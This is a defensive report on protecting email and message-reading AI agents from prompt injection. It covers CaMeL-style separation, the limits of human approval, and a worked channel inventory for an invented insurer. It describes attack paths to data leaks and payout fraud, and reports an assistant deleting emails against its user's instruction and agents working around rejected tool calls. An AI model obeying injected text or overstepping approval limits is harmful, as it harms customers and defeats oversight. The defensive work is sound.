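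The 63% figure given earlier is the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds when each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves a 0.63 chance of at least one success. For *n* independent attempts with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Attackers' success rates against real models rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, with a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts 38% success within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 using a computer screen, it predicts 86% within 10 attempts, but attacks had still failed in about a fifth of cases after 200.

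This is probably because the average combines attacks that succeed almost at once with attacks that keep failing. The formula therefore overestimates the danger from somebody who keeps sending similar emails to the same agent.

Opus 5's rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts. If later attempts work no better than earlier ones, a rough estimate for 100 attempts is between 2% and about 13%. That would be a good result for a tool that summarises newsletters, but a poor one for an agent that can change suppliers' bank details.

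Independence matters less if an attacker sends one message to each of many organisations. If each message has a 0.2% chance of success, messages to 1,000 agents would succeed twice on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The attacker would still profit, even though each organisation might reasonably consider its own risk small.

### How CaMeL keeps outside text away from the plan

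CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. It doesn't require a model to recognise an attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in the team's messages and tell him about a meeting at 3 pm.

1. A planning model receives only the manager's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
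2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs something from the messages, the interpreter gives them to a second model. This model has no tools, and it returns only the kind of value the program asked for, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The labels stay with the value when the program uses it again.
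5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

A hostile message can't add a step that searches the payroll, because the planning model never receives the message. It can still cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), separating the models fixes which actions run and in what order, but doesn't protect the values that go into them. CaMeL needs the labels to protect those values, for example by letting a policy refuse to send a confidential file to an address that came from an untrusted message.

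These labels also protect against attacks that simply limiting which tools an agent can use would miss. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can leak data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL's policy can allow an email about the meeting and refuse one that contains payroll data, even though both use the same tool.

### What the separation guarantees and what it costs

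A design like this can support a mathematical proof, which no filter or trained model can offer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves for an example plan that a labelled design of this type lets no unauthorised message out, even if an attacker completely controls the second model.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels which follow only the data can miss how untrusted text influences a program's choices. Suppose a plan sends a customer's email to the legal team if it contains a threat and files it otherwise. The manager supplied both destinations, so both have trusted labels, but the customer's text decides which one the program uses. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to track this kind of influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports gaps in CaMeL's defences and argues that designers should verify the interpreter formally.

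Strictly tracking where data comes from can make an agent much less useful. In the earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues, a defence that tracked every piece of data stopped every forged-data attack but cut the number of normal tasks the agent completed by more than half. Looser policies might lose fewer tasks, but they would need testing against attacks that exploit them. *The LLMbda Calculus* reached a similar conclusion with a banking agent. Some types of task worked only after the designers relaxed the separation, although their system made them state each exception.

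CaMeL also checks each action only when the agent is about to perform it, so an agent may spend a long time on a task before finding that the last step isn't allowed. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before anything runs and can send a faulty plan back for repair. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. Some safe plans will fail the check because it covers every path a loop could take, including ones that would never occur.

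### Why an inbox fits this design badly

CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps. Its planning model never reads the mail, so it can plan for "Find Bob's address and tell him about the meeting" but not for "Deal with this morning's email". The steps for the second request depend on the contents of the messages, since one might need a refund and another a call to a lawyer.

The planner could prepare a branch for every type of email it expects. That would work for common enquiries, but the agent would become a fixed workflow, and anything unexpected would go to a person. If the planner could read each message before deciding what to do, outside text would again influence the plan. Microsoft's Fides, a related design, hides the results of earlier tool calls from the planner, which chooses one action at a time. This is more flexible than writing the whole program in advance,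 but the planner still can't respond to the meaning of an email it hasn't seen.

An agent triggered by incoming mail has no user request to start from, so its developer has to supply a standing instruction. If that instruction is broad, most of the agent's decisions will depend on what the email says.

Labels that mark data as coming from outside don't separate honest requests from fraudulent ones either. The amount and account number on a supplier's invoice both come from outside the company. A policy that refuses every payment using outside data stops the company from processing invoices, while one that allows them all lets fraudulent invoices through. A useful policy has to compare the account number with a record the supplier can't change, as careful accounts departments already do.

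The retailer's parcel enquiries are a much better fit because the plan can be the same every time: extract an order number, check that the order belongs to the authenticated sender, look up the delivery and reply. A hostile email could supply the wrong number, but ordinary software would block access to another customer's order.

Even perfect separation doesn't stop false summaries. If a user asks what an email is about, the second model reads the email and may repeat a lie from it. CaMeL can label the summary as coming from an outsider, so the application could at least show the user a warning.

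### Whether people catch what the agent gets wrong

Requiring a person's approval in cases that software can't decide works only if that person notices the bad action. Approval screens often show too little information for this, or appear so frequently that people stop reading them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, such as a program's name but not what the program would do to the files. The two groups overlap. All the reports describe things going wrong, so they show how approval fails but not how often.

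*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports on interviews and a survey of software practitioners. Participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were busy. A manager might read 500 consecutive approvals as trust in the agent when the employee was only tired. Participants also saw agents do more than asked without crossing any permission boundary. Agents often look for another way to finish a task after a person rejects a tool call, so one rejection may not end the attempt.

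People may also stop checking without realising it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how 12 people used AI in everyday life and found that they often failed to notice lapses in their oversight. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason not to rely on staff to report that they are overloaded.

Human review can still work well. *VerificAgent* (2025) tested 60 attempts to put dangerous rules into an agent's memory. Automated checks let 13 through, and human reviewers removed all 13. With so few cases, the reviewers' true miss rate could still be as high as about 21%. The conditions were also favourable, because the entries were plain statements, such as an instruction never to ask before deleting old files. Someone assigned to review such a list has a much easier task than a support worker looking at a recipient's address.

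An email agent's approval prompt should therefore show what the action would do and where the important values came from. Employees can easily accept a prompt that reads only "Send this reply?", but they have a reason to stop if it shows that the reply contains another customer's address and that an outsider requested it. The labels in a design like CaMeL could supply that information. Ordinary software, not the model, should write the prompt, since a model deceived by the email might describe the action as routine.

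Software also has to enforce the approval step. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that software enforces some checkpoints in AI agents, while others exist only as instructions. If the only safeguard is an instruction to ask before sending, a successful injection can make the model skip the question. The approval request must also come before the action, unlike the warning from Manus.

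Companies can reduce the number of approval prompts by having software approve routine actions, but automated reviewers make mistakes too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which they missed some actions that exceeded the agent's permission when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Human attention is probably most useful when saved for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as changing payment details.

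### Relying on better models or assuming they will fail

The best argument for relying on better models is that they have quickly become more resistant to attack and can still do the work that makes an email assistant useful. In the Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), said this result excited him more than any of the model's other test scores. A separated design would prevent many of these attacks, but it would handle an ordinary inbox poorly. If attackers mostly send crude messages to many targets, a model that resists nearly all of them may prevent most of the harm.

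Willison (2025) rejects safety margins as a way to handle the remaining security failures. He discusses an *Economist* article that compares AI systems to Victorian bridges, whose builders allowed for unreliable iron by making everything stronger than necessary. Weak iron fails by chance, but an attacker deliberately looks for a weak point and can use it again after finding it. Willison would instead remove one of the three features of his lethal trifecta.

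The results of Nasr and colleagues support him most strongly. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted. This doesn't prove that Opus 5 would fail as badly, because the researchers tested older models and had a lot of computing power and feedback. But surviving 15 attempts doesn't show that Opus 5 would resist such an attacker either. The forged-data attacks are another reason for caution, since they often worked on a model that ignored nearly all ordinary injections.

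For actions that could cause serious or permanent loss, it is safer to assume that someone will eventually deceive the model. The finance agent that reads an invoice mailbox needs limits enforced by software, however well its model scores in tests. A better model is still worth paying for, because those limits will be needed less often. It may also be the main protection against false summaries.

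## Mapping the channels: a worked inventory

Limits enforced by software protect an organisation only where it has put them. To place them well, the organisation needs to know which outside messages can reach each AI system and what that system could then do.

An invented travel insurer with 400 employees illustrates the method. It receives messages through a claims inbox, a contact form, a support portal for policyholders, a chat workspace shared with hospitals and other partners, and a voicemail service that turns calls into text. Three AI systems read these messages: a sorter that files general enquiries, a claims agent that processes claims, and a staff assistant that answers employees' questions.

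### What to record

The inventory needs one list for channels and another for AI systems, because several channels can feed the same system.

| Channel | Who can write | Checks on the sender | Text passed on | Copies and conversions | Storage time | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims inbox | Anyone with the address | Sending domain | Subject, body, display name, attachments, file names | Claims database; scanned receipts become text | 7 years | Claims agent, on arrival; staff assistant, if a search finds it |
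| Contact form | Any website visitor | None | Name, email address, policy number, message | Internal ticket | 2 years | Sorter, on arrival |
| Support portal | Policyholders | Login | Message, uploads, profile name | Claims database | 7 years | Claims agent, on arrival |
| Partner chat | Partners' staff | Workspace account | Messages, files, display names | Search index | No limit | Staff assistant, if a search finds it |
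| Voicemail | Anyone with the phone number | None | Transcript, caller's number | Speech becomes text; internal ticket | 90 days | Sorter, on arrival |

| AI system | Starts when | Access it uses | Tools | Memory | Output goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | A form or voicemail arrives | Its own account, with no claims data | Create an internal ticket | None | Claims agent |
| Claims agent | An email, portal message or internal ticket arrives | A service account that can read every claim | Search claims, add a claim note, change a payout account, send a reply | Claim notes | Claims database; the sender |
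| Staff assistant | An employee asks a question | The employee's | Search mail, chat and claims; save a note | Saved notes | The employee |

The insurer has to list every field because a model receives whatever the software passes on, including parts that employees rarely read. In the calendar attacks on Gemini, the hostile text was usually in an invitation's title. A display name or a receipt's file name could also contain such text.

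The column on sender checks should record what each check proves, since a portal login identifies an account and email authentication only a domain.

Published checklists support most of the inventory's fields for AI systems. Microsoft advises organisations to establish what data an agent can access, which tools it can call and what untrusted input it receives. Google warns that malicious data in an agent's memory can lead to persistent attacks. The insurer's claim notes count as memory because the claims agent rereads them whenever it returns to a claim.

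*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes each agent by its role, its permitted tools and the other agents that may send it messages. People can easily forget the senders. At the insurer, the sorter in effect sends messages to the claims agent by creating tickets. It also matters which employees can start an agent. Microsoft warns against sharing an agent with the whole organisation, since an attacker with minimal access could use it as an entry point.

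The US standards agency, NIST, recommends a similar inventory in draft guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) suggests listing AI models and agents along with their data, integrations and permissions, and keeping a representation of AI data flows. These suggestions are for AI used in cyber defence, but the same details are useful for a claims agent. The document is a preliminary draft, and NIST is still reviewing comments, according to its page for the profile.

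### Drawing the map

The insurer can now draw its map as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. The points are senders, channels, databases, AI systems and actions. An arrow means that text at its start can reach or influence whatever is at its end. In words, the main arrows are:

- Email sender → claims inbox → claims agent
- Policyholder → support portal → claims agent
- Website visitor → contact form → sorter → internal ticket → claims agent
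- Caller → voicemail → transcript → sorter → internal ticket → claims agent
- Partner → chat → staff assistant → employee
- Claims database → claims agent and staff assistant
- Claims agent → claim notes → claims database
- Claims agent → payout account → nightly payment
- Claims agent → reply → sender

Security engineers mark trust boundaries on diagrams like this. Salesforce's *Create a Threat Model* defines trust boundaries as transitions between zones of differing trust, such as the internet and a company's internal network. An older diagram of the insurer might have shown them only at the website and the mail server. TROOPERS's *Every Component Passed Review* (2026), a conference presentation, treats tools, memory and messages between agents as separate zones, and every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. By that standard, the hand-off between the sorter and the claims agent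 is a trust boundary, although the insurer runs both.

The insurer can draw its map from what each system has permission to do, whatever the system usually does. The map then stays accurate until somebody changes a permission or connection. This avoids much of the problem raised in Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, which argues that a fixed drawing may not suit an agent because the agent's trust boundaries depend on how the model behaves at runtime. The map will include some paths that no model ever takes, but that is safer than leaving out one that an attacker can use.

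Some system designs make data paths more predictable than others. Lynch (2025) explains in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, that developers know the whole data flow in advance if the calls to the model form a fixed chain. If the calls can branch, developers can still trace every possible flow, but can't tell in advance which one the system will follow.

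For an agent that chooses its own tools, Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, recommends considering every possible combination of tools. An agent with *n* tools has 2ⁿ combinations, so the claims agent's four tools give 16, and the 15 tools that some support agents have would give 32,768. Nobody could review that many by hand, but the map needs only one arrow from the agent to each tool.

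*Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts tools into groups that make good labels for the map: trusted retrieval from sources the organisation fully controls, untrusted retrieval from sources that outsiders can influence, and actions. Searching the insurer's claims database is untrusted retrieval, even though the insurer runs the database, because customers wrote many of the descriptions in it. The database also needs a private data label because it holds medical records.

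### Searching for dangerous paths

The search uses source-sink analysis, an established method in software security that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. At the insurer, every outside sender is a source, and the sinks include changing a payout account and sending a reply.

To trigger an action, an attacker needs a path from an outside channel through a model to the tool that performs it. To steal data, the attacker needs a single model that combines all three features of Willison's lethal trifecta. The insurer should therefore trace the arrows backwards from its private data as well as forwards from its outside senders.

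Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives an example from software development. An outsider posts a request in a public project asking for information from a private one. An agent working for an employee can read both projects. Microsoft's system labels the request as untrusted and the private project as private. If the agent's context has both labels, a policy stops it from posting in public.

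To search by hand, somebody starts at each group of outsiders and follows every arrow, writing down the route until it reaches a sink or returns to a point already on it. At every AI system on the route, they note what private data it can reach and who sees its output. They should continue past a sink if its result goes back into the system, as claim notes do.

As with the ServiceNow agents, reviewing the components separately would miss most of these paths. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* points out that access reviews confirm each tool has a legitimate purpose but rarely check whether untrusted content could trigger a harmful sequence of tool calls. Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of STRIDE, a long-established way of classifying threats, arguing that it misses multi-step attacks. The *Multi-Agentic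 system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, applies a list of known threats to systems with several cooperating agents.

Software can do part of the search. Invariant Labs has built a scanner that uses a method it calls toxic flow analysis. The scanner draws a graph of an agent's tools, labels how trusted and sensitive they are, and scores dangerous sequences. It covers tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, so it would probably miss the insurer's voicemail service. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but puts it in the "Assess" category, meaning that it is worth exploring rather than ready for general adoption.

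### Three paths through the insurer

Anyone can email the claims inbox, and the claims agent reads each email with access to every claim. A hostile email could lead the agent to look up other customers' medical records and include them in its reply. The agent has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and no employee sees its replies before they go out.

A path from the contact form to a payment runs through two AI systems. The insurer knew an email might ask the claims agent to redirect somebody's money, so ordinary software allows the agent to change a payout account only when it is working on an internal ticket. The insurer assumed that only employees wrote internal tickets, but the sorter also writes them, using messages that any website visitor can send. If a visitor poses as a customer and asks to change the bank details on a claim, an accurate summary will include the request.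 The claims agent then receives it in an internal ticket, and the software allows the change.

The sorter has no access to claims and can't make payments, so a reviewer who looked at it alone would probably approve it. The weakness is that the insurer treats the sorter's tickets as employees' work. Support tickets copied from Zendesk to Jira can lose the record of where they came from in the same way. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) treats a model's output as a possible source of untrusted information, which would be a better rule for the insurer's tickets.

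An attack through the partner chat can succeed even if the AI system only answers questions. Suppose a thief takes over a hospital employee's chat account and posts a message claiming that the hospital has changed banks and that the insurer's finance team has confirmed the new account. A claims handler later asks the staff assistant where to send a £20,000 payment. The assistant finds the message and repeats it, and the handler pays the thief.

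*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. The agent has to read the message to answer the question, and the false information affects its answer even though it doesn't mistake the message for a command. The agent might also save the account number as a note, which would plant a false memory.

### Ranking the paths

The insurer can't fix everything at once, so it should rank the paths by how bad the result would be, whether anyone could undo it, and which checks stand between the model's decision and the harm. A check counts fully only if it would still work after the message had deceived the model, so an instruction telling the agent to be careful doesn't count.

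Many organisations would instead score each path. Suppose the insurer rates consequence and ease of attack from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. For comparison, the table adds a nuisance path, in which a website visitor gets the sorter to file an enquiry in the wrong queue.

| Path | Consequence × ease | Score | Can the insurer undo it? | Checks that hold if the model is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
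| Claims email to medical records | 5 × 2 | 10 | No | None |
| Contact form to payout account | 4 × 2 | 8 | Partly, if the bank recovers the money | Employee approves payments over £1,000 |
| Partner chat to hospital payment | 4 × 3 | 12 | Partly, if the bank recovers the money | Employee makes the payment, but may rely on the assistant's answer |
| Contact form to wrong queue | 2 × 5 | 10 | Yes | Employee can move the enquiry |

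The leak of medical records gets the same score as a misfiled enquiry, because multiplying the ratings lets a high rating for ease offset a minor consequence. The payout path ranks last, although its only check doesn't apply to smaller payments. If the same method worked on 30 claims of £1,000 each, the insurer would lose £30,000 without anyone having to approve a payment.

The scores also depend heavily on a guess about how easy each attack is. Raising the ease of the medical records attack from 2 to 3 would increase its score from 10 to 15 and move it from joint second to first. The insurer has little evidence for choosing between those numbers because measured success rates depend so much on the attacker, as the tests of SecAlign showed. NIST's draft recommends calculating and prioritising AI risk differently from other software risk because AI systems are generally less predictable, but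 it gives no formula.

Sorting by consequence first, then reversibility, then checks puts the medical records path at the top. The two payment paths tie on consequence and reversibility, so the checks decide their order. The payout path ranks second because smaller payments can go through without an employee. The wrong queue comes last. The same idea appears in course slides from UT Austin as "Scrutiny scales with the sink".

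This ordering could lead the insurer to spend too much on a very unlikely disaster, so likelihood should still affect how much the insurer spends and how it chooses between paths of similar severity. But an irreversible loss shouldn't rank below an inconvenience just because it seems unlikely.

### A harmless tracing test

People draw maps from documents and memory, so some of the arrows will be wrong or missing. The insurer can check the map by sending a recognisable message through each channel and recording where it appears. The message contains no instructions or requests, so it is much safer to use on live systems than a simulated attack.

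An unusual but plausible detail, such as a lost purple cello, makes a better mark than a random code because a model is likely to mention it in a summary and a transcription service can transcribe it correctly. Each field should have its own mark, perhaps a purple cello in the body of an email and a green harp in the attachment, so that the insurer can tell which field reached each place.

1. Choose the marks and search every system to confirm that they don't already occur.
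2. Tell the people who run the systems, and use a dummy customer so that the test can't affect a real claim.
3. Send each message from an outside account or phone, as a customer or partner would.
4. After an hour, a day and a month, search inboxes, databases, tickets, chat, logs, search indexes and the AI systems' stored notes.
5. Ask the staff assistant ordinary questions that might retrieve the message.
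6. Add an arrow for each unexpected appearance, then delete the test records.

Suppose the voicemail mark turns up in the claims inbox, although the map had no arrow from voicemail to that inbox. An old forwarding rule sends a copy of every out-of-hours transcript there. The transcript passes the sender checks because it comes from the insurer's own domain, even though a stranger supplied the words. The claims agent's reply would go to the voicemail service, so a caller couldn't collect medical records this way, but might still get the agent to add a false note to a claim.

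A mark that appears somewhere shows that text has travelled there, but text may also have had an effect where no mark appears. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that a model may copy its input, paraphrase it, compress it, reduce it to a single decision or ignore it. A search for "purple cello" would miss a summary that mentions only a musical instrument, and it would find nothing if the sorter's only output was a choice of queue. To test whether a message affects that choice, the insurer can send pairs of messages that differ in one fact and check whether the queue changes. It should repeat each pair several times, because a model can give different answers to the same text.

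*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* reports that CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used code-checking tools, can't follow data through a call to a language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) proposes a tool that looks for such data flows after they have happened, including cases where an agent reuses outside text in a later session. The insurer's test should also catch some of those cases, because it includes a month-long wait.

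Chance also affects whether a search retrieves the message. If the staff assistant fails to mention the cello in 20 independent attempts, the true retrieval rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. A successful trace shows only that a message can reach a model. Finding out whether the model would obey a hostile message takes a separate test.

### What the inventory can miss

A vendor may add AI to a product that the insurer already uses. NIST notes that organisations may struggle to keep their inventories current as AI becomes part of existing systems, and that bought-in AI can be hard to identify. If the support portal's vendor switched on automatic summaries, the insurer would have a fourth AI system while its inventory still listed three. Such a change can also bring in new channels quickly, as when Zendesk extended AI replies to email and web forms.

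Employees also install assistants themselves. In *When AI assistants go rogue*, Shepherd describes how Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected the OpenClaw assistant to her email and told it not to act without her approval. It deleted large numbers of her emails anyway. The incident shows how much access one employee can give an assistant, though it wasn't an attack.

Surveys suggest that unofficial AI use is common, though their figures are rough. Shepherd works for Ivanti, a software company whose research found that 42% of office workers use generative AI at work. He also reports that 46% of office workers say their employer did not provide some or all of the AI tools they use. The second figure is higher than the first, so it may cover more than generative AI, or it may refer only to people who use AI. If it refers only to AI users, about 77 of the insurer's 400 employees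 would be using unofficial tools. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a report by the security company Netskope, which found that 47% of employees use personal generative AI accounts at work. At the insurer, that would be 188 people.

Neither survey figure counts assistants connected to an inbox, which matter most here. The insurer's mail administrator can list the outside applications that have permission to read employees' mail. That list won't reveal an employee who pastes messages into a chatbot, so it also helps to ask employees, without threatening to punish them. ITWeb's *Governing AI agents becomes a top priority for business* reports a poll at a webinar on governing agents, in which 71% of respondents could not name every agent in their organisation. They had chosen to attend, and the host sells products for governing agents, so they may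 not be typical.

Official tools can produce unlisted agents too. Microsoft's *Agent Security Playbook* covers several ways to build agents in Microsoft 365, including from SharePoint content. A list taken from only one tool would leave out agents built with the others.

Old messages can become a new source when someone connects an archive to an assistant. If the claims inbox receives 300 emails a day and the insurer keeps them for seven years, the archive holds about 770,000. Most of them arrived before anyone was checking for prompt injection. An email that had no effect when only people could read it might have an effect once an AI system can retrieve it. The inventory therefore records storage times, and the insurer should find out whether deleting an email also removes it from the search index.

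Outside text can also be hard to recognise once it is in an internal record. *APPA* (2026) includes a test in which an agent replies to a public forum thread and then files an internal ticket. The agent has to handle the thread in a separate branch of its work so the untrusted text can't affect the ticket. The insurer's claims agent has no such separation. It reads a customer's email and writes a claim note, and the database lists the agent as the author.

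NIST's draft suggests sorting network traffic into external traffic and internal traffic from people, AI systems and other software. These categories are useful for monitoring a network, but the forwarded voicemail transcript would count as internal. The insurer therefore needs to record on its map who first supplied the words in each record, as well as which account saved them.

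## Governing the channels: ownership, rules, testing and response

The travel insurer's map shows that a website visitor could redirect a claim payment, but not who is responsible for preventing this. Marketing runs the contact form, customer services runs the sorter, and the claims department runs the claims agent. A vendor supplied the agent and can update the model inside it. Each team and the vendor made a sensible decision about its own part, but nobody decided to let a stranger's web enquiry lead to a change of bank details.

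### Who decides what

| Role | Must decide | Can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner of the channel | Who may write in, and how people serve the channel without AI | Where the text goes next |
| Owner of the AI system | Which records, tools and memory the system gets | Who really wrote an "internal" ticket |
| Security team | Which checks an action needs, and when to disconnect a channel | What customers need from a reply |
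| Privacy team | Which personal data the system may use, and how long logs last | Technical routes between systems |
| Vendor | Default settings, model updates, and what the product records | How the customer has connected the product |

Marketing can close the contact form but can't change what the claims agent does with a ticket. The claims department can restrict its agent, but may not know that the sorter creates tickets from web enquiries. Security could notice the connection, but could miss it if it reviewed the two systems a year apart.

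*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, also assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt an AI system, system operators run it, and data custodians control permissions to use the data. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The insurer is the system operator for both the sorter and the claims agent, so the standard makes it responsible for both. The standard doesn't specify which employee must close a path that runs through the two systems.

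One solution is to give every dangerous path a single owner, the person accountable for the harm it could cause. The head of claims would own the path to the payout account, even though the message enters through marketing's form, and could insist on changes to the sorter. Because the head of claims also has targets for settling claims quickly, the security team should be able to block a connection, and only a named executive should be able to overrule that decision, in writing.

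### Rules by consequence

The insurer can't write a rule for every message, but it can write one for every action. Reading and drafting may run automatically. Sending data out, changing identity details, paying and deleting need a check that ordinary software enforces outside the model. For the claims inbox, the rules might look like this:

| Action by the claims agent | Automatic? | What ordinary software enforces |
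|---|---|---|
| Read and file an email | Yes | The agent can open only claims linked to the sender's address |
| Draft a reply | Yes | The draft stays unsent |
| Save a claim note | Yes | The note carries the original sender's name and never counts as an approval |
| Send a fixed acknowledgement | Yes | The agent can't change the wording |
| Send claim details | After a check | The recipient matches the address on the claim, and medical details go only to the portal |
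| Change a payout account | After a check | The customer confirms in the portal, a notice goes to the old contact details, and payments wait two working days |
| Pay a claim | After a check | The account has passed its check, and an employee approves |
| Delete a record | After a check | An employee approves, and the system keeps a copy for 30 days |

The limit on reading matters more than it appears to because software can't reliably judge whether a paragraph contains somebody else's medical history, even though it can easily compare two email addresses. If the agent never opens another customer's claim, its reply can't disclose it. The rule "Reading may run automatically" is therefore safe only when the agent has access to very little besides the message.

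The payout rule now applies equally to internal tickets, so the customer has to confirm the change whoever wrote the ticket. Meta's assistant lacked a working check of this kind when it sent password resets to strangers. The two-day wait also applies to small payments, which were not reviewed before.

Under these rules, a thief who controls a customer's mailbox can still get ordinary claim details, and one who also has the portal password can confirm a new bank account. The notice sent to the old contact details gives the customer a chance to object, unless the thief controls those too.

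Sorting by consequence also saves staff time. Suppose the inbox receives 300 emails a day, and six ask for a new payout account. Spending five minutes on each of those six would take half an hour. If an employee instead spent two minutes approving every reply, the work would take ten hours a day.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, recommends that organisations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends requiring human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. System designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when an action needs approval.

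Their advice on moderate-stakes actions is less convincing. They suggest that several agents approve these actions, and that a human also approve when the stakes are high. If all the agents read the same hostile email, they may make the same mistake, particularly if they run on the same model. A payout change needs evidence from outside the email, and having more agents read the email doesn't provide it.

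The NCSC's advice on using AI agents for cyber defence also proposes ranking actions by risk. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions to automate are often ones that advise a person without affecting a system directly. That ranking doesn't fully suit the insurer, where a false answer from the staff assistant could lead a claims handler to pay £20,000 to a thief. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wants more research on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. At the insurer, an answer that contains bank details should go through the same check as a payout change, with the software showing the account number from the verified partner record.

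### Approval before a new connection

A new channel, tool or memory can create a dangerous path even if nobody changes the model. The insurer should require approval before anyone connects one, as it would before giving a new employee access to the payment system. ETSI's specification requires threat modelling, a structured look at possible attacks, whenever somebody introduces or updates a setting. This would cover a vendor's new "summarise this ticket" switch as well as a new agent.

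David C of the NCSC equates the worst outcome of prompt injection with the worst outcome of giving an attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The approver can use this as a test. If customer services wants voicemail transcripts to go straight to the claims agent, for example, the approver should ask whether the insurer would let an anonymous caller use the claim search and the payout tool. If not, the connection needs tighter permissions first.

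Once approved, the agent can start with limited access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend deploying agents gradually, with more autonomy only as evaluations support it and a way to revoke it. The claims agent might draft replies to voicemails for a month while employees record every correction. It could then send fixed acknowledgements, and perhaps never be allowed to do more. A good month shows that the agent handles ordinary callers well, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle attackers, who may not have tried yet.

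An agent's memory needs its own approval because it lets one message affect how the agent handles later ones. The approver should know who can cause the agent to save a note, who can read it, when it expires and how to remove it.

If a harmless connection takes six weeks to approve, employees may connect something themselves without approval. The insurer could let the AI system's owner approve a read-only tool the same day and reserve the full review for connections that give access to private data or to an action listed in the lower half of the table.

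### Testing again after a change

*AI Insights* warns that tests and safeguards rarely carry over fully between model versions or vendors. The insurer needs a fixed set of test messages to resend after every change to the model, the instructions, a tool or a filter.

The test set should include hostile messages for every inbound channel and harmless ones that resemble them, such as a customer forwarding a fraud warning. Testers should use dummy claims, record tool calls and count the honest requests that the new version fails to handle.

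If the old model makes an unauthorised tool call in 2 out of 200 hostile tests and the new one does so in 6, the rate has tripled, but with so few failures the difference could easily be chance. Even no failures in 200 independent tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% for attacks like those tested, and an adaptive attacker could succeed more often.

Software checks call for a stricter standard. If the payout tool accepts even one unconfirmed account, the check has a bug, and the insurer should keep the tool off until someone fixes it. These checks also keep working when the model changes, which makes them easier to rely on over several years, but they still need retesting because a vendor may rename a tool or add another that skips the check.

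The insurer needs to know about a change before it can test it. ETSI reissued its specification in December 2025 as a European Standard, EN 304 223, with essentially the same requirements. Under the standard, system operators "shall" tell users before updating a model, but developers only "should" help operators evaluate model changes, for instance through early access. A vendor could therefore meet every mandatory requirement without letting the insurer try a changed model in advance.

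The insurer can close this gap by asking for a contract that provides notice of model changes, time to test them, the option to stay on the old version for a while, and new AI features that are off by default. A small insurer may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. It can still run its tests weekly, so that an unannounced change goes unnoticed for days instead of months, and limit the agent's permissions so that a week of faulty behaviour would do only tolerable harm.

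### Logs that lead back to the message

If a customer complains that a payment went to the wrong account, a basic log will show that the claims agent changed the account, but not which message led to the change.

The insurer can solve this by giving each message an identifier on arrival and attaching it to every copy, ticket, summary and note that comes from the message. For each tool call, the log should then record:

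- the identifiers of everything in the model's context
- the model version and its instructions
- the tool, the values sent to it, and the result
- which software check ran, and who approved the action

The investigator can now trace the account change to an internal ticket, and the ticket to a web form submission. The joint guidance recommends keeping a similar record of the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved. It also recommends denying agents write access to the logs, so that a deceived agent can't erase the evidence.

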